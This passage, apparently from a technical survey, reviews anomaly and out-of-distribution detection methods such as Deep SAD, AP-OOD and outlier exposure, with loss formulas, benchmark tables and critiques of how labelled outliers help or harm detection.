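In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which tested models that read text in images, more varied labelled data helped a trained probe decide when the model should abstain on other datasets. On average, trained probes transferred between datasets less well than checking whether the model gives consistent answers when asked repeatedly, which takes no training. The probe trained on the most varied dataset did slightly better than this check, with an average accuracy of 67.5% on other datasets.

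Training models directly to abstain has had mixed results. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), fine-tuning models on questions about time gave them some ability to abstain on other kinds of question, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tests probes with an added "cannot answer" output for questions that lack the necessary information. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on one dataset refused 91% of the answerable questions in another. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe transferred much better and reached 68.2% accuracy on a new dataset, but listing "cannot answer" as an option in the prompt, with no training, gave 70.2%.

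## Anomaly detection with a few labelled anomalies

The methods described so far detect outliers from the outputs of a model built for another task, such as classifying images or answering questions. In anomaly detection there is often no such model. A factory may have thousands of recordings of a machine running normally and a handful of recordings of faults, and the only task is to detect further faults. The normal data have no class labels, so there is no softmax probability to use as a score.

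In 2019, Ruff and colleagues proposed Deep SAD ("deep semi-supervised anomaly detection") for cases where a few anomalies are labelled. It extends an unsupervised method, Deep SVDD ("support vector data description"), in which a neural network maps each input to a point and the score is that point's distance from a fixed centre. A high score means that the input is unfamiliar, the opposite of a high softmax score.

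### The Deep SAD loss

The training set has n unlabelled inputs, most of them normal, and m labelled ones. D(x) is the squared distance between the centre and the point to which the network maps input x. Deep SAD minimises

loss = 1/(n+m) · Σ_unlabelled D(x) + η/(n+m) · Σ_labelled D(x)^y + (λ/2) · Σ‖W‖²

The sum over unlabelled inputs pulls them towards the centre, on the assumption that nearly all of them are normal. In the sum over labelled inputs, y is +1 for a known normal input and −1 for a known anomaly. A normal input therefore adds its squared distance, while an anomaly adds 1/D(x), which is large near the centre and small far from it. The weight η sets how much the labelled inputs count. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights W small. With no labelled inputs, the loss is the same as in Deep SVDD.

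Suppose the network's output has two dimensions and the centre is at (1, 1).

| Position of the point | Squared distance | Loss if normal | Loss if a labelled anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 1.4) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (1.6, 1.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 5) | 25 | 25 | 0.04 |

Suppose the centre is (1, 1), η = 1, and one normal input and one labelled anomaly both map to (1.3, 1.4). Without weight decay, the loss is the average of the normal input's squared distance from the centre, 0.25, and the inverse of the anomaly's squared distance, 4, which gives 2.125. If training moves the anomaly to (4, 5), the loss falls to 0.145. Moving it further barely lowers the loss, so anomalies can end up scattered in any direction, as Ruff and colleagues intended. They also tried subtracting the anomaly's squared distance, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged.

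A network could make every normal example's distance from the centre zero by mapping all inputs to the centre. Deep SVDD avoids this by using a network without bias terms or bounded activation functions. In Deep SAD, enough labelled anomalies also prevent it, because an anomaly at the centre produces a very large loss. Training starts from the encoder of an autoencoder, and the centre is the mean of the encoder's initial outputs.

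With unlimited training data, normal data contribute p_in(x)·D(x) to the loss at x, and labelled anomalies contribute k·p_out(x)/D(x), where k is η times the ratio of labelled anomalies to normal inputs. A network flexible enough to set D(x) separately at every input minimizes the loss when D(x) = √(k·p_out(x)/p_in(x)).

In this ideal case, Deep SAD ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio for the labelled anomalies, so, like a rejection model, it would miss anomalies on the opposite side of the normal data from the labelled ones. Real training falls well short of this ideal because the labelled anomalies are few and the network starts from features learned without them, so only experiments can show where the trained network places unfamiliar anomalies.

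### One known kind of anomaly and eight new ones

Ruff and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. They treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, drew labelled anomalies from only one of the nine, and tested on all nine. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the 90 combinations of normal class and known anomaly class. The second figure in each cell is for an ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled anomalies from everything else. The top row shows results for Deep SVDD.

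| Labelled share of training data | MNIST: Deep SAD, classifier | Fashion-MNIST: Deep SAD, classifier | CIFAR-10: Deep SAD, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8, – | 89.2, – | 60.9, – |
| 1% | 96.4, 92.8 | 90.0, 74.4 | 72.6, 55.6 |
| 5% | 96.7, 94.5 | 90.5, 76.8 | 77.9, 63.5 |
| 10% | 96.9, 95.0 | 91.3, 79.0 | 79.8, 67.7 |
| 20% | 96.9, 95.6 | 91.0, 81.4 | 81.9, 80.5 |

Even 1% labelled anomalies, about 50 images alongside 5,000 normal ones, raise the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by nearly 12 points. These anomalies all come from one class, which supplies a ninth of the test anomalies, so detecting that class perfectly would add only about 4 points. On average, then, the labelled anomalies also helped to detect the other classes.

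On Fashion-MNIST, the labels added at most about two percentage points. An isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest of the data, reached 91.6% with default settings and no labels. This was better than Deep SAD with any share of the data labelled. The result is a counterexample to Ruff and colleagues' conclusion that semi-supervised detection "should always be preferred" when some labels are available, because the choice of detector mattered more than the labels.

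The same is true of their six small tabular datasets, where 1% of the training data were labelled anomalies. Deep SAD beat Deep SVDD on all six, in one case by 27 points. But a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, beat Deep SAD on four of them without training on labelled anomalies. The comparison favours the older method, because Ruff and colleagues chose its settings to maximise AUROC on a tenth of the test set.

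### Variety and contamination

In another experiment, the labelled share stayed at 5% while the labelled anomalies came from more classes. Unlabelled anomalies made up 10% of the rest of the training data. The table gives Deep SAD's AUROC.

| Known anomaly classes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Deep SVDD) | 86.5 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 78.2 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 80.5 | 75.2 |
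| 3 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 87.3 | 80.4 |

Spreading the same number of labels over more anomaly classes helped on every dataset. Part of the improvement comes from coverage, since with five known classes more than half of the test anomalies belong to one of them. The experiment does not separate this effect from better detection of new classes.

Contamination lowers the scores because the loss pulls hidden anomalies towards the centre. The next table uses one known anomaly class and a 5% labelled share, and varies the share of hidden anomalies, which come from all nine classes.

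| Hidden anomalies | MNIST: Deep SVDD, Deep SAD | Fashion-MNIST: Deep SVDD, Deep SAD | CIFAR-10: Deep SVDD, Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8, 96.7 | 89.2, 90.5 | 60.9, 77.9 |
| 5% | 89.4, 93.5 | 80.6, 81.5 | 59.6, 74.0 |
| 10% | 86.5, 91.2 | 76.2, 78.2 | 58.6, 71.8 |
| 20% | 81.5, 86.6 | 69.3, 74.8 | 57.0, 68.5 |

Deep SAD outperforms Deep SVDD throughout, but the labels do not make up for contaminated data. On Fashion-MNIST, Deep SAD loses 12 points when contamination rises from 0 to 10%, far more than the labels ever added. The isolation forest loses only about one point over the same range.

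Deep SAD is still in use. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) builds on it to detect electrical arcs between a train and its overhead wire. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) extends a method for computing p-values for the inputs a detector flags so that it also works with Deep SAD.

### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

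Average detection performance over nine classes can rise even when detection of some classes gets worse. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) examined each class separately in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*.

They fix the false-alarm rate, usually at 5% of normal inputs, and measure recall, the share of anomalies that the detector catches. At that threshold, recall is 100% minus FPR95. A detector's scoring bias is the best recall that any detector of the same type could reach, minus its own recall. Nobody knows the best possible recall, but it cancels out when two detectors are compared, leaving the relative scoring bias:

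ξ(s, s′) = recall of s′ − recall of s

For example, s could be Deep SVDD and s′ Deep SAD, so a positive ξ would mean that the labelled anomalies helped. If both detectors give normal inputs scores that follow N(0,1), the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is 1.645. If anomaly scores then follow N(1,1) under s and N(3,1) under s′, recall is 26% for s and 91% for s′, and ξ is 65 percentage points.

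Their main theorem gives a number of validation examples sufficient to estimate ξ to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If a share α of the examples are anomalies, this number grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/(α²ε²), provided the score distributions are smooth enough. The guarantee is very conservative. For an error of 10 points, 95% confidence and α = 0.1, it requires more than 1.2 million examples, even though a recall measured on 1,000 anomalies has a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

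A bigger limitation is that the validation anomalies must come from the same distribution as the anomalies that occur in use. A developer who had such a sample could train on it. The theorem therefore helps to measure the harm from unrepresentative labels after the fact, but not to predict it.

In one experiment, the normal class was Fashion-MNIST's "top", with 6,000 training images, and the labelled anomalies were 600 images of another class. The table gives recall, in per cent, averaged over 100 runs, with classes ordered from most to least similar to shirts. The last column weights shirts and sneakers equally.

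| Test anomalies | No labels (Deep SVDD) | Deep SAD, shirts | Deep SAD, sneakers | Deep SAD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trouser | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

After training on labelled shirts, the detector caught nearly all pullovers and coats, most of which it had missed before, but its recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%. These large gains and losses nearly cancelled, so mean recall over the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%. A reader who saw only the mean could conclude that the labels did no harm.

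Labelled sneakers improved detection of footwear and bags and did almost no harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the labelled anomalies are to the normal data. Shirts look like tops, so the network has to change its features a lot to separate them, and this alters the scores of everything else. Sneakers are already fairly easy to separate, so the network changes less.

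This complicates Lee and colleagues' advice to train on outliers close to the inliers, because shirts are close to tops on only one side instead of surrounding them. In Ye's experiments, near anomalies of a single kind gave both the largest gains and the largest losses.

The pattern was the same on measurements of mobile-phone spectrum, where the anomalies are four kinds of radio attack. Without labels, the detector caught 99% of wideband attacks and almost no narrowband ones. After training on 2,000 examples of one narrowband attack, it caught more than 90% of both narrowband kinds, but recall on the two wideband kinds fell to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack changed little. A security team would naturally label the attacks its detector was missing, but here that would have lost it about half of its protection against the others.

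Mixing kinds of labelled anomaly helped, even in unequal amounts. With sneakers at only a tenth of the weight, recall on boots was 87%, against 29% with shirts alone. But recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, stayed at 10% or below in every mixture, worse than with no labels. Similarity in pixel values imperfectly predicts which classes will become harder to detect. Bags and dresses are equally far from shirts in pixel values, but shirt labels made detection worse for bags and better for dresses.

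Ye and colleagues found similar effects with three other detectors trained on labelled anomalies. Two of these detectors score an input by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. The size of the damage varied, and an autoencoder trained with labelled shirts still caught 90% of boots.

### Five labelled outliers in a table of records

Fraud, medical and industrial data usually come as tables and may include very few known anomalies. *Consistency-guided semi-supervised outlier detection in heterogeneous data using fuzzy rough sets* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven detectors on 20 public datasets of 226 to 11,183 rows, using as few as five labelled outliers.

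COD uses the labels only to weight the columns of the table. For each column, it computes how much each row differs from the others, then takes a weighted sum over the columns. A column gets more weight the better it separates the labelled outliers from 100 rows that are probably normal. In a small example with four patients, one of them ill, body weight sets the ill patient apart and gets a weight of 2.0, while age gets 0.92 and sex gets 0.67.

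The table gives averages over the 20 datasets, in per cent. False alarms among a detector's highest-scoring inputs lower AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, but have little effect on AUROC when outliers are rare.

| Detector | Training uses labelled outliers | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | No | 79.9 | 40.6 |
| ECOD | No | 78.0 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD | No | 62.9 | 25.3 |
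| Deep SAD | Yes | 75.7 | 37.4 |
| DevNet | Yes | 78.8 | 53.2 |
| PReNet | Yes | 78.9 | 54.2 |
| COD | Yes | 84.4 | 55.4 |

The isolation forest had a higher AUROC than all five of the earlier semi-supervised methods, but DevNet and PReNet, two neural networks that learn an outlier score directly, had a much higher AUC-PR. Labels therefore seem to help most at the top of the ranking, which matters most if people can check only a few alerts. Chen and colleagues chose the isolation forest's number of trees using the same five outliers, so it was not quite unsupervised in this report's sense. ECOD, which flags values in the tails of each column's distribution, has nothing to tune and did nearly as well.

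The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. On Wilt, a botanical dataset, the isolation forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while PReNet reached 93% with five labels. Like the outliers clustered at zero in the one-dimensional example, Wilt's outliers are probably not unusual in the way the isolation forest assumes. On Cardio, a set of medical records, the isolation forest scored 93% and PReNet 78%.

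Chen and colleagues also raised the number of labelled outliers from five to 30. The semi-supervised methods generally improved, and with 30 labels PReNet beat the isolation forest on 15 datasets and COD beat it on 16. But DevNet and another neural network, FEAWAD, got worse with more labels on Audiology, a set of hearing records, and COD got worse on Cardio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the added outliers behaved differently from the others, so the labels conflicted.

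The setting for these results was favourable because the labelled outliers were drawn at random from the same outliers used in the test. Even so, five or 30 labels were not always better than none. However, the semi-supervised methods also had to handle contamination from the remaining outliers.

The companion study *Label-Informed Outlier Detection Based on Granule Density* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 84.9% with five labels for a related density-based method. It comes from the same group and uses the same 20 datasets and many of the same baseline figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

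### From no outliers to thousands in text

A detector that works without outliers but can also use them would suit a developer who expects to collect more over time. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, built one for language models that summarise or translate.

A language model represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors average these vectors and measure how far the result is from the averages of the training texts. Averaging can hide an anomaly. If every normal text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), an unusual text with tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same average, (0, 0).

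AP-OOD replaces the plain average of a text's tokens with weighted averages, one for each of its learned vectors w₁ to w_M. Each average gives more weight to tokens that point in its vector's direction, and AP-OOD compares it with the same average over the whole training corpus. The squared differences add up to a distance d². Without outliers, training minimises the average d² of the training texts minus the sum of log‖w_j‖². The log term stops the learned vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero.

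With outliers, AP-OOD's loss is d² for a normal text and −λ·log(1 − exp(−d²)) for an outlier. With λ = 1, the loss is 2.35 for an outlier at d² = 0.1 and 0.05 for one at d² = 3, so the outlier term has the same effect as Deep SAD's inverse distance. The ideal solution also has the same form. It is d² = log(1 + kR), where R is the likelihood ratio for the training outliers and k is a constant, so AP-OOD also depends on which outliers the developer has.

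Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, with 100,000 articles as the normal data. The training outliers were up to 10,000 pages from C4, a broad web crawl of the kind used as an auxiliary outlier set. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Test outliers | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD, no outliers | Deep SAD, 10,000 outliers | AP-OOD, 10,000 outliers |
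|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 74.2 | 12.9 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 36.1 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Reddit posts | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the two news datasets, which are closest to the BBC articles, the better way of combining tokens removed most of the errors without any outliers in training, and adding outliers removed nearly all of the rest. On the Reddit posts and dialogues, AP-OOD, Deep SAD and a simple binary classifier all achieved near-perfect results with just eight outliers. The version trained without outliers is not strictly unsupervised, because Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings by how well it detected held-out outliers from the auxiliary set.

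Translation from English to French was much harder. For this task, they used 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, and tested on eight datasets, six of which appear below.

| Test outliers | AP-OOD: without, with outliers | Deep SVDD, Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1, 11.6 | 96.1, 20.1 |
| Subtitles | 66.4, 29.3 | 74.6, 39.0 |
| News, 2014 | 95.1, 63.2 | 98.8, 71.0 |
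| IT documents | 21.9, 16.9 | 46.3, 17.4 |
| Legal documents | 89.2, 95.9 | 91.5, 96.0 |
| Medical documents | 61.6, 79.8 | 68.9, 81.6 |

With 100,000 outliers, AP-OOD's mean FPR95 over all eight datasets fell from 75% to 49%, but its detection of legal and medical documents got worse. Deep SAD also did worse than Deep SVDD on these two datasets, so the likely cause is the choice of outliers rather than a problem with one detector. Hofmann and colleagues warn that outliers unlike those seen in use can put the boundary in the wrong place.

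## Outlier exposure: from millions of auxiliary outliers to a handful

One way to avoid the mismatch that probably hurt AP-OOD on legal and medical documents is to train on outliers so varied that most later ones will resemble something in the collection or at least look unfamiliar in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this method, called outlier exposure, in 2018. They assumed that developers rarely know in advance which outliers will turn up, so they kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and relied on the network to learn general signs of unfamiliarity.

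For image classifiers, the method uses the confidence loss, which pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a finished classifier for ten more epochs with this loss, with a weight of 0.5 on the outlier term. They chose the weight using artificial outliers, such as random noise and training images blended, recoloured or cut into shuffled tiles. Unlike the tuning of ODIN and the boundary GAN, this needed no sample of the test outliers.

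The trained classifier's formula, P = w·q + (1 − w)/K, suggests why a broad set of outliers might help. Training on house numbers lowers the weight w only for similar images, while training on a varied set lowers it for a much wider range of images. Only experiments can show whether the network also becomes unsure about images unlike any in the set.

### Auxiliary sets and overlap

The auxiliary outliers for classifiers of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Those for classifiers of Tiny ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. Text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

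Hendrycks and colleagues took test outliers from the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-1K, the standard set of 1,000 classes, so they removed all CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and all ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K.

The auxiliary set excludes CIFAR-100's images but may still contain other web photographs of the same subjects, such as apples. A CIFAR-10 classifier that rejects CIFAR-100's apple images may therefore have trained on other photographs of apples.

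### The results in 2018

The table compares the softmax baseline before and after outlier exposure, averaged over eight or nine outlier datasets. The false-alarm rate is the share of inliers that the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers. This report's FPR95 swaps the roles of inliers and outliers.

| Inliers | False-alarm rate: before, after | AUROC: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3, 0.1 | 98.0, 100.0 |
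| CIFAR-10 | 34.9, 9.5 | 89.3, 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7, 38.5 | 73.1, 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3, 14.0 | 64.9, 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5, 28.2 | 66.5, 90.6 |

The networks are small by current standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Outlier exposure gave much better results than artificial outliers. Adding it to the network trained with the boundary GAN cut the false-alarm rate from 37.3% to 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.2% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100.

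Hendrycks and colleagues cite their SVHN classifier as evidence that what a classifier learns from known outliers generalises to new kinds, because it trained with natural photographs as outliers and then rejected emojis and photographed letters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an SVHN classifier in Lee and colleagues' experiments rejected nearly every unseen outlier after training with only CIFAR-10 as outliers, so it didn't need a broad set. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a better test, since training with house numbers as outliers had not helped it reject other photographs. With web images as the outliers, its false-alarm rate fell from 47.5% to 17.3% on Places365 and from 38.7% to 12.1% on LSUN.

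Outlier exposure helped much less with near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the false-alarm rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. When a Places365 classifier was tested on 69 kinds of scene outside its 365 classes, the false-alarm rate was 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after.

Outlier exposure also works with models that have no classes. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of an image pixel by pixel, gives house numbers higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it further on pairs of one inlier and one outlier with the loss

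max(0, number of pixels + nll(inlier) − nll(outlier))

where nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is high for improbable images. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the inlier's by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. This repaired the reversal without making a good detector, since the false-alarm rate was still 86.9%.

### Variety and size

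The number of outliers mattered less than their variety. Fine-tuning typically used about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and using only 50,000 images worked almost as well. But using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the auxiliary set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUC-PR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and fifty to only 85.3%.

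Training on outliers closer to the inliers had mixed effects. In the text experiments, detection improved a lot when Hendrycks and colleagues made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the inliers, because the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial cues. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse.

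Hofmann and colleagues point out that a large, varied set of outliers is not always available, for example when translating from a less widely spoken language. Two studies tested how well detection works with only a handful of outliers, but they chose those outliers very differently.

### One to ten images from each test class

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was pre-trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled images from about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the near-outlier case in which outlier exposure had barely helped.

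They then trained a new final layer on the transformer's internal features, with 100 outputs for the CIFAR-100 classes and ten for the CIFAR-10 outlier classes. The detection score is the sum of the probabilities of the 100 inlier classes. They repeated the outliers to balance the training, so with one image per outlier class, each image appears 500 times to match the 500 images in each CIFAR-100 class.

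The table gives AUROC in per cent. The method in the first row uses no outliers and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features normally vary.

| Known images per outlier class | CIFAR-100 inliers, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR-10 inliers, CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| 1 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
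| 10 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

Ten images removed about two thirds of the remaining error in the first case. But the known outliers came from the same ten classes as the test outliers. The network was trained on one picture of a truck and then had to recognise other trucks, so the experiment measures how well it learns a new class from very few examples. It does not show whether ten pictures of vehicles and animals would help the network detect other kinds of object.

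Fort and colleagues also drew the known outliers from the test classes in their experiment on DNA. The inliers were sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. When the detector treated all the known outliers as a single class, one known sequence from each of those 60 classes raised AUROC from about 77% to 84%, and 100 from each raised it to 88%. The benchmark also has 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, which could have supplied the known outliers for a test on unseen classes.

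Much of the performance came from pretraining, but fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 also helped. Without fine-tuning, the transformer reached 88.7% with one known image per outlier class, while the fine-tuned network reached 96.2% with none. The labels in ImageNet-21k also mattered, since a transformer pretrained without labels scored 88.8% and one pretrained with them scored 93.1%, although the two were about equally accurate on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of vehicle and animal, so even the detector with no known outliers had probably learned about objects like the test outliers.

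Fort and colleagues also replaced outlier images with words, using CLIP. This model was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions and can measure how well an image matches a text. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.7%. The added names again describe the test outliers exactly, so the method suits a developer who can list the likely outliers but has no pictures of them.

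### Few, one and zero outlier images

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) treated one class of a dataset as normal and the others as anomalies, and kept the known outliers separate from the test anomalies. For CIFAR-10, they took the known outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding the CIFAR images. For a set of 30 ImageNet classes, they took them from ImageNet-22K, excluding the 1,000 standard classes, which include all 30. The ImageNet outliers therefore share no classes with the test anomalies, but the CIFAR-10 outliers may still include other web pictures of cats or trucks.

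They compared two detectors, an ordinary classifier that separates normal images from outliers and a hypersphere classifier that keeps normal images near a fixed centre. The hypersphere classifier uses the loss that AP-OOD later adopted, and without outliers it reduces to Deep SVDD.

The next table gives AUROC when both detectors use the full auxiliary set. The last column is for CLIP, which was given no training images from the task.

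| Normal data | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier | CLIP, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Bird species | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 90.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 59.0 |

On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier unsupervised method, which scored 91.6%. This is a stronger result for small outlier sets than Fort's, because the known outliers came from different classes than the test outliers. The hypersphere classifier beat the ordinary one when there were very few outliers, up to about eight on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet and the birds, possibly because its loss still pulls normal images together when the outliers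 give little information.

In the experiment with a single outlier image, an evolutionary algorithm searched the auxiliary set for the image that gave the highest test AUROC. With the best image for each class, the hypersphere classifier averaged 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. The best single image performed about as well as 32 random ones. A developer could not have found these best images, because the search used the test anomalies. When the algorithm searched for the worst image instead, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.3%, below the 64.8% of Deep SVDD with no outliers.

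The worst images more often had colours similar to those of the normal class. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that the usual advice to train on near outliers may fail when there are very few of them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that training on labelled shirts made a detector of tops much worse at recognising boots.

CLIP needed no outlier images. When ships are the normal class, it compares each image's similarity to "a photo of a ship" with its similarity to "a photo of something". If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.22, CLIP multiplies the gap by 100 and converts the result into an anomaly score of 1/(1 + exp(5)), or 0.7%. Unlike Fort's version, this method doesn't use the names of outlier classes.

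Even when the task provides no outlier images, CLIP almost certainly saw similar ones, such as cats and trucks, among its 400 million captioned training pictures. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, but cite a test by CLIP's developers in which removing images that overlapped with the evaluation data barely changed average performance. CLIP did poorly on handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 59%, but fine-tuning it with auxiliary outliers raised this to 96%.

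Training with random photographs as outliers works poorly for some anomalies. On MVTec-AD, a set of factory photographs whose anomalies are defects such as damaged screws, the hypersphere classifier reached about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while the best methods scored about 99%. Adding more random photographs made almost no difference. More outliers were needed when many classes counted as normal and only one as anomalous, which is closer to the usual problem of detecting outliers for a classifier.

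### Outlier exposure on larger datasets

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on small and large datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and 300,000 random images as the auxiliary set, outlier exposure raised the softmax baseline's average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. No other training method in the comparison did as well. But when the inliers were some of Tiny ImageNet's classes and the test outliers were its other classes, outlier exposure lowered AUROC from 79.8% to 78.7%.

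They then moved to full-size photographs and a larger network, ResNet-50, with either Places, a large collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr, as the auxiliary set. The new classes come in an easy and a hard version. The table gives AUROC on the hard version, whose classes are closer to the known ones, using the network's largest class output as the score.

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Exposure to Places | Exposure to YFCC15M |
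|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| New ImageNet classes | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| New bird species | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| New car models | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| New aircraft models | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

Ordinary training beat exposure to YFCC15M on all ten tests, including the easy versions, and beat exposure to Places on eight. Both exceptions were tests on new ImageNet classes, where exposure to Places gained at most about two points.

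Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the auxiliary set and the test outliers. They used the network's internal features to find each test outlier's nearest neighbours in the auxiliary set, then averaged the distances. AUROC fell as this distance rose, on both the small and the large datasets. A second measure, based on maximum mean discrepancy, gave the same pattern. For small test images of textures and scenes, the nearest neighbours in the combined training data were auxiliary images, but for the large datasets they often were not.

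On this account, outlier exposure did well on the small benchmarks largely because the 300,000 random images already included pictures much like the test outliers. That weakens the claim that it teaches the network to recognise unfamiliar images in general. However, the evidence is a correlation, and dataset size may also matter for another reason. Many Flickr photographs show objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the loss may teach the network to be unsure about images it should recognise. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of distance.

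### Relabelling and varying the auxiliary outliers

More recent methods keep the auxiliary set but change how the network uses it. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the uniform label is part of the problem. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. Training the network to give all three classes equal probability discards this information.

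Their method replaces the uniform label with the network's own prediction at a higher temperature T. Suppose the logits for a school bus are 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for truck. The ordinary probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. At T = 4.5 they become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49, which serve as the target label. Training adjusts T along with the network's weights. One term of the loss pulls the target towards the uniform distribution, and another pulls the network's prediction towards the target.

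Wan and colleagues support this by proving that uniform labels shrink the differences between class outputs, and by deriving an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of inliers and outliers. A lower upper bound does not necessarily mean a smaller gap, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

The table compares methods on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Each cell gives FPR95 for near outliers, then far outliers, as this report defines these terms. T2FNorm rescales the network's internal features during training and uses no outliers. MixOE blends inliers with outliers, while DAL and DOE alter the auxiliary outliers to make them harder or more varied.

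| Method | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | No | 48.2, 31.7 | 54.8, 58.7 | 54.8, 35.4 |
| T2FNorm | No | 26.5, 12.8 | 58.5, 51.3 | 55.7, 25.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 19.8, 13.1 | 30.7, 54.8 | 52.6, 35.2 |
| MixOE | Yes | 51.5, 33.8 | 55.2, 63.9 | 58.0, 40.1 |
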